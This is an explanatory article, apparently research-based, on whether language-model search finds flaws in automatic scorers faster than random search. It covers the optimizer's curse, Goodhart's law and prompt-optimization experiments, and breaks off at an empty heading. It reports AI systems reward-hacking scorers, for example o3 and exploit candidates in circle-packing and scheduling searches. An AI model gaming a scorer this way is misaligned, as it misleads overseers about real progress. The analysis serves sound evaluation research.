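# Do language models find flaws in a scorer faster than blind search?

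## What is being compared, and what would "faster" mean?

Automated search with a language model is a way to improve a prompt, program or plan by repeated trial. The model writes candidates, an automatic scorer gives each one a number, and the search keeps those with the highest numbers. Engineers use this method to write schedulers and other systems software, and mathematicians use it to look for new constructions.

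The score stands in for something people want, and it can rise when that thing does not improve. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, and found that candidates often raised the score without any useful progress. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Older search methods, which change programs at random, produce it too. A language model might find a flaw in the scorer in fewer tries than these methods because its training text covers how tests and metrics work, or it might need more because it tends to write what a sensible programmer would write.

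### One search loop, step by step

An early and simple version is OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced. Its main use was to find an instruction that makes a model better at a task such as school arithmetic. One round goes like this:

1. The search program assembles a prompt for the first model. It contains a description of the task, three sample problems, and the best 20 instructions so far with their scores, worst first.
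2. The first model answers that prompt eight times, which gives eight new instructions.
3. A second model works through a fixed set of training problems under each new instruction, and a program counts the correct answers. For arithmetic the set was 3.5% of 7,473 problems, or about 260.
4. The new instructions join the list with their scores, and only the top 20 go into the next prompt.

The search ran for 200 rounds by default, which allowed up to 1,600 candidates. In one run, the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5% on the training problems. By the sixth round the search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%, and at round 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%.

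Current systems keep this structure and usually evolve code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists five stages: pick a parent program from the pool, build a prompt around it, ask the model for a change, run the evaluator, and store the result. An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem statement, a naive first program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Some newer systems replace the single model call with a coding agent that reads files, runs tests and fixes its own errors before it submits a candidate.

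The proposer is the program that generates candidates, such as a language model or a random mutation rule. The scorer is the automatic procedure that gives each candidate a number. In OPRO, it consists of the second model and the answer count. A clean test would change the proposer and keep the scorer, starting point and selection rule the same.

### A scheduler with a missing check

Suppose an operator wants a program that assigns computing jobs to machines, and the intended goal is for all 100 jobs to finish early. The scorer runs the program's schedule in a simulator and divides 100 by the number of minutes until the last scheduled job ends. A decent program's schedule takes 50 minutes, so it scores 2.0 jobs per minute.

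Nobody wrote a check that all 100 jobs are in the schedule. A program that schedules ten jobs and drops the other ninety can finish in five minutes and score 20, although it really completes two jobs per minute, like the decent one. The missing check is a scorer flaw, a systematic gap that lets a candidate score well without serving the intended goal. The program that drops ninety jobs is an exploit, because it owes its high score to the flaw. (The example is hardly far-fetched: Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found the same hole in a published scheduling benchmark.)

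This definition does not require intent. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a case that looks more like a slip. A language model was editing code that shrinks the stored context a model consults as it writes. The code was supposed to keep a fixed number of entries, but one edit deleted the few characters that cut the list to length, so the program kept everything. The scorer did not check the length, and this program got the best score, 95.6. After the researchers fixed this flaw, the best scores for the two affected runs were 68.2 and 27.0.

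Noise is a different problem. If the simulator draws job lengths at random, the same program may score 2.1 on one run and 1.9 on the next. A search that keeps the highest of many scores will tend to keep a lucky one, which causes what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Bäuerle and colleagues saw both problems in AlphaEvolve. Some programs tricked the evaluation function by returning an unexpected data type, and in other runs scores rose gradually by chance.

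Running the scorer again usually separates a lucky score from an exploit, since luck averages out and an exploit keeps its score. This fails when the luck comes from problems that are reused in every run. OPRO, for example, scores every instruction on the same few problems, so an instruction that happens to suit them will suit them every time. The remedy is a held-out score, computed on data or checks that played no part in choosing the candidate. Yang and colleagues found training accuracy often 5% to 20% above test accuracy. Fresh jobs alone would not expose the scheduler program that drops ninety jobs, because it would drop ninety of the new ones too, so the scheduler needs a new check.

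### Blind search and three kinds of knowledge

Blind search proposes candidates without any knowledge of what they mean. It may draw programs at random, or make random edits such as deleting a line or swapping a variable, and it may still keep the candidates that score well. An informed proposer, here a language model, makes proposals that reflect knowledge of the task, scorers or both.

Language models can far outperform random mutation on honest work. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single edit could repair a short function with up to five planted bugs. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, and with five bugs it produced no repair in 100,000 trials. A small model trained on programmers' recorded code changes did fix all five. Those repairs required coordinated changes toward a correct program, whereas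 the exploit in the cache example required only deleting the length cut, which a random edit could also have done. An exploit in a language model's output is therefore weak evidence that it came from the model's knowledge.

"Knowledge" also covers three different things, and experiments often change more than one of them at once.

The first is general knowledge of scorers from training. Text about software contains many examples of validators with missing cases and benchmarks that people have gamed. A model trained on this text might try a schedule with missing jobs even if its prompt doesn't mention that the scorer fails to check for them.

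The second is the scorer's own text or code, when the proposer can see it. In the scheduler's case, the proposer could then see that the code has no completeness check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests how large the effect could be. It found that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second suite where it could see the entire scoring function. METR also noted that the second suite may have been harder and that the software around the model differed, so visibility can't account for the whole ratio.

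The third is scores from earlier rounds. Suppose one candidate loses two jobs through a bug and its score rises from 2.0 to 2.04. A proposer that sees both programs and both scores has a clue that losing jobs raises the score. Blind search uses scores only to decide which candidates survive, while an informed proposer can also use them to write the next candidate. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters when the goal is real improvement rather than finding flaws in a scorer. The search did worse when they hid the scores and showed only the ranking of past instructions. They also asked for 50 instructions in one step, without rounds of feedback, and on arithmetic none beat the starting instruction. The full loop had beaten it comfortably after about 40 proposals.

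A language model can therefore be informed and still get no feedback. Independent sampling, or best-of-n, draws n candidates from the same proposer and keeps the one with the highest score. This removes the third kind of knowledge but keeps the first two.

### Two opposed expectations

One hypothesis is that language models find flaws faster because of what they already know. Scorers fail in recurring ways, training text describes many of them, and a model that can write working code can write a program to exploit a flaw it suspects. Random edits mostly produce broken programs and would have to hit on the same trick by chance. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) favour this hypothesis in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes of unexpected machine behaviour. They conclude that models with human common sense "supercharge" the old failures, although the earlier hope was that such models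 would stop gaming their objectives.

An experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues gives some support for this. They ran a larger and a smaller OpenAI model on a problem of packing circles into a square, where the best legitimate score is about 2.636. A checking agent flagged 8% to 17% of the larger model's candidates as exploits and none of the smaller model's. With the checking agent off, the larger model's runs produced raw scores above ten billion, while the smaller model's never exceeded 2.636. There were two runs per condition, and the larger model was more capable overall, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from knowledge of scorers in particular.

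The opposite hypothesis is that language models find flaws more slowly than blind search because they give high probability to candidates that look like ordinary, sensible solutions. This tendency can be called a plausibility prior. Few schedulers in the training text throw away ninety jobs. If such a program is improbable enough, the model may go through thousands of ordinary schedulers before writing one, while random deletion frequently produces programs that drop jobs.

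Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, give the clearest sign that language models tend to return to familiar programs. They ran chains in which a model edited a small program 300 times, and they accepted every valid edit. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the edits returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random replacement of program parts showed no comparable convergence. But they measured program structure and had no scorer, and a narrow range of structures would keep a model from exploiting a scorer only if the exploits lie outside that range.

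Dharna and colleagues describe a case that fits this second view. An agent learning Minecraft, which started from a model of human play in general, found a glitch that registered an item as obtained when the agent had never crafted it. A second agent, which started from a model of the opening minutes, when people reliably craft basic tools, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers guessed that the second agent had a stronger prior for obtaining the item properly.

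Both hypotheses could hold for one model on one scorer. A scheduler that "defers low-priority jobs" and never returns to them looks like normal engineering, so a language model might well write it early. A scheduler that starts jobs at minute minus 40 doesn't look like normal engineering. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the exploit resembles ordinary code and whether the proposer can infer that the strange option would score well.

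### Five ways to be faster

The simplest measure of speed is the number of evaluations, meaning candidates scored. It suits cases where scoring uses most of the resources, and it applies to both blind search and language models. Oved and colleagues set their budget this way, giving each method 40 separate runs of 200 proposals. The count is less clear for coding agents, which may run the evaluator several times on drafts before submitting one candidate.

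Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, track how much computing the proposer uses. The same number of tokens can produce very different numbers of candidates. With the same model and 40 million tokens each, Ishibashi and colleagues got 452 candidates from a system built on coding agents and 1,510 from one built on single calls. Random edits use no tokens, so a comparison with blind search needs money or computing time instead. Published work has no standard measure. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) found one project reporting search effort in hours and dollars, another in simulations and a third in minutes.

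Time to first exploit is the number of candidates or tokens before the first exploit appears, and it depends on whether an attempt counts or only a success. *BenchShield* (2026) separates the two in 456 agent runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Runs without an exploit have no time to report, and averaging only the other runs makes a search that rarely finds exploits look faster than it is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) handles this by plotting the share of runs in which a hack has occurred by each point. Its models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory and a way to find the hidden answer, and often needed several games before the first hack. *SimHack* (2026), which concerns training a model rather than searching with one, defines "onset" as the first training step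 at which at least half of sampled attempts exploit the flaw, which may be long after the exploit is discovered.

Measuring the share of known flaws found requires a scorer whose flaws were listed beforehand, and it favors searches that find many different flaws. A user of the search would care most about the share of runs whose winner is an exploit. This can be lower than the share of runs that contain an exploit, since a scheduler that drops two jobs and scores 2.04 loses to a legitimate one that scores 2.3.

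Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scheduler's scorer has four flaws. Besides the one already described, it accepts two jobs on one machine at once, start times before zero, and job lengths that the candidate reports. Three proposers get ten runs each, with 5,000 candidates per run. One is a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens per candidate, one is a model that answers in 2,000 tokens, and one makes random edits.

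| Proposer | Candidates to first exploit (median of runs with one) | Tokens to first exploit | Flaws found over all runs | Runs won by an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Short answers | 100 | 200,000 | 2 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Random edits | 3,000 | none used | 3 of 4 | 8 of 10 |

Long reasoning is five times faster than short answers if speed is measured by the number of candidates, but five times slower if it is measured by tokens. Random edits are the slowest by number of candidates but find the most flaws. The short-answer model is second fastest by number of candidates but spoils every run.

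The ranking of search methods can also change with budget, even under a single measure. Oved and colleagues compared three methods on a task about the cost of copying data between cloud regions. One of them came last when judged on one run and first when judged on the best of forty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that any report of exploit rates give the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the opportunity to inspect tests or scoring code, and the rule for deciding what counted as an exploit.

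A comparison should also report the time to the first good honest solution alongside all of these numbers. A language model that writes working schedulers a thousand times faster than random edits will probably reach some exploits sooner because more of its programs run. If it also finds honest improvements sooner by the same factor, it is a faster searcher in general, with no special ability to find flaws.

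## How does the number of candidates inflate the winning score?

Whether random edits or a language model produce the candidates, a program keeps the one with the highest score. This selection makes the winner look better than it is, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. It occurs even when the scorer has no flaws and the proposer uses no knowledge, so measuring what a language model's knowledge adds requires accounting for this effect first.

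### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. They analysed a manager who estimates the value of several options, correctly on average, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The manager is disappointed by the amount that estimate exceeds the option's true value. Auction economists call the same effect the winner's curse.

With three equally good options, the winner's estimated value exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. This gap, called the disappointment, shrinks as the true values move apart, because estimation error then determines the choice less often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the original figures upward. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the best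 option is chosen 73% of the time.

The scheduler example shows how the number of candidates comes in. Suppose for now that every candidate is honest and schedules all 100 jobs. Real rates vary around 2.0 jobs per minute, and the simulator's random job lengths add an error that is zero on average. Both follow a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, and they are independent:

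score = real rate + error

The variance of the scores is then the sum of the two variances. Write *s* for the standard deviation of the scores, and *m(n)* for the average of the largest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is

2.0 + *s* × *m(n)*

Only part of the winner's lead over 2.0 is real. Among candidates with the same score, the average real lead is a fixed fraction of the lead in score:

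λ = variance of real rates / (variance of real rates + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, λ is one half, and real rate and error each supply half of any lead on average. Statisticians call λ the reliability of the score. The winner's expected real rate is 2.0 + λ × *s* × *m(n)*, and its score overstates this by (1 − λ) × *s* × *m(n)* on average. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an equivalent formula and applies it to both choosing a machine-learning model and best-of-n sampling.

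The number of candidates affects the winning score only through *m(n)*. The chance that a normal draw exceeds some value *x* falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the largest of *n* draws tends to lie near the value that one draw in *n* exceeds, so *m(n)* is roughly √(2 ln *n*) for large *n*. This approximation is too high at practical sizes. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a better approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, for *n* from 2 to 100 million. It is within 1% of the exact values at the sizes below.

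Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 jobs per minute, and half of their variance is real. The results, rounded, are:

| Candidates | *m(n)* | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected real rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.21 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 0.39 |

The overstatement almost quadruples from the first row to the last, but the real rate rises too. For any mix of real variation and noise, the real rate never falls as the search grows, because λ can't be negative and *m(n)* always grows with *n*. If all candidates were equally good, λ would be zero and the winner's whole lead would be luck, but the winner would still be no worse than the average candidate. With Gaussian noise, a larger search is therefore never harmful, but it is wasteful, since going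 from 100 to 10,000 candidates takes a hundred times the work and raises the real rate by less than 0.15 jobs per minute.

An inflated score is therefore no reason to reject the winner. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the winner's overestimate from regret, the loss from failing to choose the truly best option. In the paper's simulations of business experiments, choosing the option with the highest observed result produced the least regret, though that result was too high as a forecast. The scheduler's operator is in the same position. If noise affects all candidates equally, correcting their scores shrinks every lead by the same fraction and doesn't change their order.

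The calculation helps check whether a search has found anything. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to GEPA, an optimizer in which a language model reads about failures and rewrites the prompt. In one run, GEPA scored nine candidates on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. If none of the nine had been better than the starting prompt, the best would typically still have shown a gain of 2.6 points. The one edit GEPA accepted gained 0.8 points on those questions but lost 6.2 on the test questions.

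### Adding a rare exploit

Now suppose each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of being the exploit that drops ninety jobs and scores 20. The best of 10,000 honest programs scores only 2.77 on average, so an exploit wins whenever the *n* candidates include one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^*n*. The operator wants the whole list done, so the exploit's real rate counts as zero.

| Candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected real rate, honest candidates only | Expected real rate with exploits |
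|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.25 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.39 | 0.00 |

The expected real rate peaks at about 20 candidates and then falls, while the winning score keeps rising. In any single run, the change is abrupt because the winner is an ordinary scheduler until the first exploit appears.

When the bonus is smaller, it takes more candidates before exploits usually win, because an exploit has to outscore lucky honest candidates. Suppose exploits are just as rare but score only 0.6 jobs per minute more than honest programs on average, with the same spread. An exploit then wins about 7% of searches with 100 candidates, a third of searches with 1,000, and 83% of searches with 10,000. Larger searches have higher winning scores, and very high scores are so much rarer among honest candidates that an exploit eventually becomes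 the likely winner, even though honest candidates outnumber exploits by 999 to 1.

These two examples correspond to two kinds of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such collapses into four categories. The honest schedulers are an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the score is the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they stress that the effect occurs with every inexact measure.

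In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among schedulers with scores around 2, a higher score means that jobs tend to finish sooner, but above 3 it means almost only that jobs are missing.

The other two categories concern actions. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals works against the measure. The same exploit could fall into different categories depending on how it arose. If a random edit deletes the line that schedules the last ninety jobs, no adversary is involved. A language model that drops those jobs because it found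 the missing check is closer to an adversary, even if the two programs are identical.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Bayesian statistics can correct the regressional kind, but the extremal kind involves a sharp change in behaviour and is harder to anticipate. Here, the Bayesian correction is to multiply each lead by λ. The extremal kind is hard to anticipate in the table because an operator who tried 4 candidates and then 16 would see real improvement and have little reason to expect trouble at 10,000.

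*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) covers a case between bell-shaped noise and a separate class of exploits. It keeps the model of goal plus independent error and changes only the shape of the error. With normal errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and the error distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values. So if a scorer is occasionally very wrong, a larger search can pick a worse winner, even if nobody could point to one specific flaw in the scorer.

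Held-out data may not reveal such an error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decisions chosen with one predictive model and checked with another trained on separate data. This removes luck in the first sample, but both models can share a systematic bias, and the optimizer then finds decisions that both overrate. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimates of employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 sampled papers on such decisions, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. Researchers working on the real refugee problem have since established gains with a method that doesn't depend on a predictive model. A search that scores candidates with a simulator or a reward model has the same problem if the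 final check uses a similar simulator or reward model.

### Best-of-n against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this subject before today's program-search systems existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested how far one can optimize against a reward model, a program trained to rate answers as people would. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. In the best-of-*n* tests, a language model wrote *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one the proxy scored highest. As *n* grew, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and could later fall.

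The derivation above shows that if the proxy's rating were the gold rating plus normal noise, more answers would always have raised the gold score. Gao and colleagues made the same argument, and concluded that either the noise was not normally distributed or another kind of Goodhart effect caused the fall.

They also discussed causal and adversarial Goodhart. In the causal case, if informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and selection then favours long answers that are no better. They expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They did not expect any adversarial effect, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Three years later METR was recording such behaviour in o3, so the earlier curves may be a poor forecast for current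 proposers.

### Sixteen test problems or 256

How large is the luck component in a real loop? Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the most detailed measurements. In their main experiments a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, improves its own instruction over 20 generations. One generation goes like this:

1. The model reads its current instruction and four problems that it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
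2. It works through a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 problems under each version.
3. The loop compares each version's accuracy with that of the current instruction on the same problems. Under greedy acceptance, the usual rule, it adopts the best version if this one did better at all.
4. The next generation starts from the instruction now in force and uses the same selection set again.

The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and doing school arithmetic (GSM8K). Each task had 600 held-out problems.

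In their statistical model, a rewrite's measured gain is the sum of its true gain, an error shared by all four rewrites, and an error of its own. The shared error arises because all four are compared with the same current instruction on the same 16 problems. If that instruction happens to do badly on those problems, all four rewrites look better than they are. The shared error can't affect which rewrite comes first, so the optimizer's curse depends only on the true gains and individual errors. The formula above gives the size of the curse, with *m(4)* = 1.03. On a fresh selection set, the shared error is zero on average.

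Accepting a rewrite only when it scores higher also adds bias. Suppose a single rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured gain is correct on average, but the loop adopts it only when noise raises that gain by more than one standard deviation. In those cases, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

Such cases are common because most rewrites did harm. Hu and Tang scored every candidate from some runs on the 600 held-out problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC it did so 75% to 100% of the time. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Stronger proposers did little better. With only 16 selection problems, the best rewrite's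 true lead over its generation's average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

This limits the claim that Gaussian noise never makes a larger search harmful. The scheduler's operator had to choose among new candidates, whereas this loop can also keep its current instruction. If all rewrites are slightly harmful, noise will sometimes make one look like an improvement, and the loop will adopt a worse instruction while recording a gain. More rewrites per generation make this more likely. Early runs on Banking77 seemed to show such a decline, but later runs did not. The later runs ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, well within the margin of error, while their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points.

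Those later runs belonged to the main study, for which Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each. These are the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 problems | The same, 256 problems | Real gain, 16 problems | Real gain, 256 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
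| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection problems and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Using 16 times as many problems cut the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. According to the formula, this should shrink the overstatement by a factor of 4 where luck dominates and by up to 16 where real differences dominate. The table shows reductions by factors of 4 to 13, which fit this range, although the formula strictly applies only to a fresh selection set.

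Reusing the selection set lets luck build up over the generations. With 16 problems, the current instruction's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three generations and by 13.6 points in the second half of the run. But reuse also makes a lucky instruction hard to beat, because a rewrite has to match that luck on the same problems. In later adoptions, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for a fresh set gives 9.7. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in and say that they did not isolate its cause. For first-generation adoptions, which reuse does not affect, the model agrees well with the average (9.1 points observed and 9.0 calculated with 16 problems) but is off by several points for individual tasks.

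Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules as a remedy, but none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The first was a significance test. The second was a Bayesian rule that used earlier runs to estimate how much of a measured gain was likely to be real. The third, a split-half rule, picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 problems, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and the split-half rule 1.6 points behind, though these differences could be due to chance. The significance test gave up 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger because it was too cautious. In eight runs of the smaller model, it adopted two rewrites, while greedy acceptance adopted 22. In a separate analysis of single decisions on fresh problems, stricter rules did help, mostly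 because they adopted fewer rewrites.

A more modest remedy, scoring only the first and the latest instruction on 64 fresh problems, worked better. It takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a run with 16 selection problems uses. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, though it doesn't improve the search itself.

Established prompt optimizers overstate their progress in the same way. When GEPA chose among candidates using 16 validation problems from TREC, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. With 256 problems and the same budget, the reported gain was 17.0 points and the real gain was 19.0. The small set did not hurt the real gain, apparently because scoring each candidate used less of the budget, so GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of 9. MIPROv2, another optimizer, searches a fixed pool of instructions,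 so a smaller validation set could not give it more candidates. Its real gain on TREC roughly doubled with the larger set, from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

Hu and Tang's experiments measure how much luck inflates the winning score. They tested short instructions on problems with known answers, and did not examine program search or coding agents, where exploits are a better-known problem. Their numbers are best taken as a baseline. If the winning score in a search on 16 problems can be 15 points too high without any flaw in the scorer, a gap of that size is not evidence of an exploit.

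### Why similar candidates count as fewer

So far *n* has been the number of independent candidates, and few searches produce those. Two rewrites of one prompt give the same answer to most problems, so they tend to be lucky and unlucky together. Suppose that the scores of any two candidates have a correlation of *r*. Each score is then the sum of a part common to all candidates and a part of its own. The common part lifts or lowers everyone, so only the individual parts can put one candidate ahead, and their standard deviation is √(1 − *r*) times that of the scores. The winner's expected lead becomes

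*s* × √(1 − *r*) × *m(n)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 candidates leads by 1.77 standard deviations, about the same as the best of 16 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the lead falls to 0.79, less than the best of three independent candidates would have. Exact copies add nothing to the lead. The 300 edits in the language-model chains that Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky recorded kept returning to the same program structures, so they may amount to far fewer independent candidates.

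Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied archives in which candidates were very close in quality. The archives came from 12 runs of four prompt optimizers on a task of detecting toxic comments in six languages, and held 152 candidates, 138 of them distinct. Each optimizer had returned one prompt per run. Marchenko and Somov asked whether it had overlooked a better one, judging each prompt by its accuracy in the language it handled worst.

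On the test data, the best prompt in an archive beat the returned one by 2.1 points on average, but the researchers had picked that prompt for its test score. So they chose the best prompt on one half of the test data, measured it on the other half, and repeated this over 200 splits. The advantage was then −0.1 points, and the data rule out an average advantage above 1.1. They call the candidates of one archive "practically equivalent". λ was therefore close to zero, and the 2.1 points were luck.

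If the candidates are equally good, none of the winner's lead is real, whereas if they give similar answers, the lead is small. The second effect also appears in Marchenko and Somov's data. On the toxicity task, the optimizers' final prompts gave a different answer from the starting prompt on 8.8% of test examples, compared with 4.2% for hand-made one-line edits. Two prompts can differ in accuracy only on examples that they answer differently, so luck could affect the edits' gains less. Across the study's three tasks, the uncertainty of the final prompts' gains was 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as for the edits.

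Resampling the test examples corrects for the correlation between prompts even when its size is unknown. Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 random resamples and scored all the prompts on each one, so that the scores of prompts with similar answers rose and fell together. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, to simulate no prompt beating the starting one, and recorded the largest gain left in each resample. For 36 prompts on CivilComments, a set of online comments in English, this largest gain averaged 2.7 points. The best prompt had actually gained 1.9 points, less than expected from chance alone. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with the 1.4 expected from chance, so some of that gain was probably real.

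The scorer can also change how similar the scores are. On CivilComments, the group of comments with the lowest accuracy often differed from prompt to prompt, so the search was comparing prompts on different examples. This made their scores less correlated, and for the same number of prompts the gain expected by chance was about twice as high as on MultiNLI. The number of entries in a log can also overstate how many candidates could win. The optimizer EvoPrompt filled 25 of its 48 archive places with prompts whose answers the scoring program mostly could not read, and these had no real chance of winning.

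Some searches average the ratings of several language models in the hope that their errors cancel, but this works less well when the judges have similar biases. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, although their average becomes much less noisy. Adding judges can therefore make scores look steadier while barely reducing the effect of a preference they share, which is a flaw in the scorer.

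### What the count leaves out

None of these formulas depends on how the candidates were generated. Ten thousand independent random edits have the same *m(n)* as 10,000 independent programs from a language model. If the two sets of scores also have the same spread and reliability, luck inflates the winning score by the same amount in both.

One comparison by Hu and Tang comes close to testing this. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write the instructions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model still did the tasks. With 16 selection problems, the larger model found better instructions, and the real gain on TREC nearly doubled, from 13.7 to 26.1 points. Luck inflated the final score by about as much as before. The excess over held-out accuracy barely changed on Banking77 (13.2 and 13.7 points) or GSM8K (19.6 and 21.0), and its rise on TREC from 17.3 to 22.3 was within the margin of error.

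The share of exploits among the candidates, however, can differ enormously between proposers. In 10,000 tries, a proposer that writes an exploit once in every 100 will produce about 100 exploits, while one that writes an exploit once in every 100,000 will probably produce none.

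## How does a proposer's knowledge change the number of tries needed to hit a flaw?

How long a search runs before its first exploit depends on how often the proposer writes one. In the simplest model, every candidate is an independent draw and has the same probability *p* of being an exploit. All of *n* draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

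The average wait is 1/*p* draws. The median is shorter, about 0.69/*p* (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), because a few very long waits pull up the average. If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, half of all searches find one within 693 draws.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues build a theory of decisions under limited resources on this model in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). They define the difficulty of a search as the logarithm of the average wait, so halving *p* always adds the same amount of difficulty. Researchers who sample a language model repeatedly on one problem use the same formula for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which they call pass@*k*. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) is a recent example.

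### Knowledge measured in bits

To compare two proposers on the same flaw, divide one *p* by the other and take the logarithm to base 2:

bits = log2(*p* informed / *p* blind)

Each positive bit halves the typical number of tries needed to hit the flaw. Zero bits means the knowledge doesn't change that number, and negative bits mean blind search typically needs fewer tries.

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, call this quantity active information. (Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, but the measure is only a ratio of probabilities, and using it doesn't require accepting his other views.) Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Someone who knows that every digit is even has 3,125 combinations to consider instead of 100,000, a gain of 5 bits. If the person is wrongly told that every digit is odd and tries only those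 combinations, the lock never opens. Knowledge of what good programs look like could similarly keep a model from finding a flaw if the exploit looks nothing like a good program.

The number of bits depends on which blind search is the baseline. Random characters almost never form a working program, so any language model would have an enormous advantage over them. Random edits to a working program are a much stronger baseline. The cache exploit, for example, required deleting only a few characters.

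### Two flaws with opposite answers

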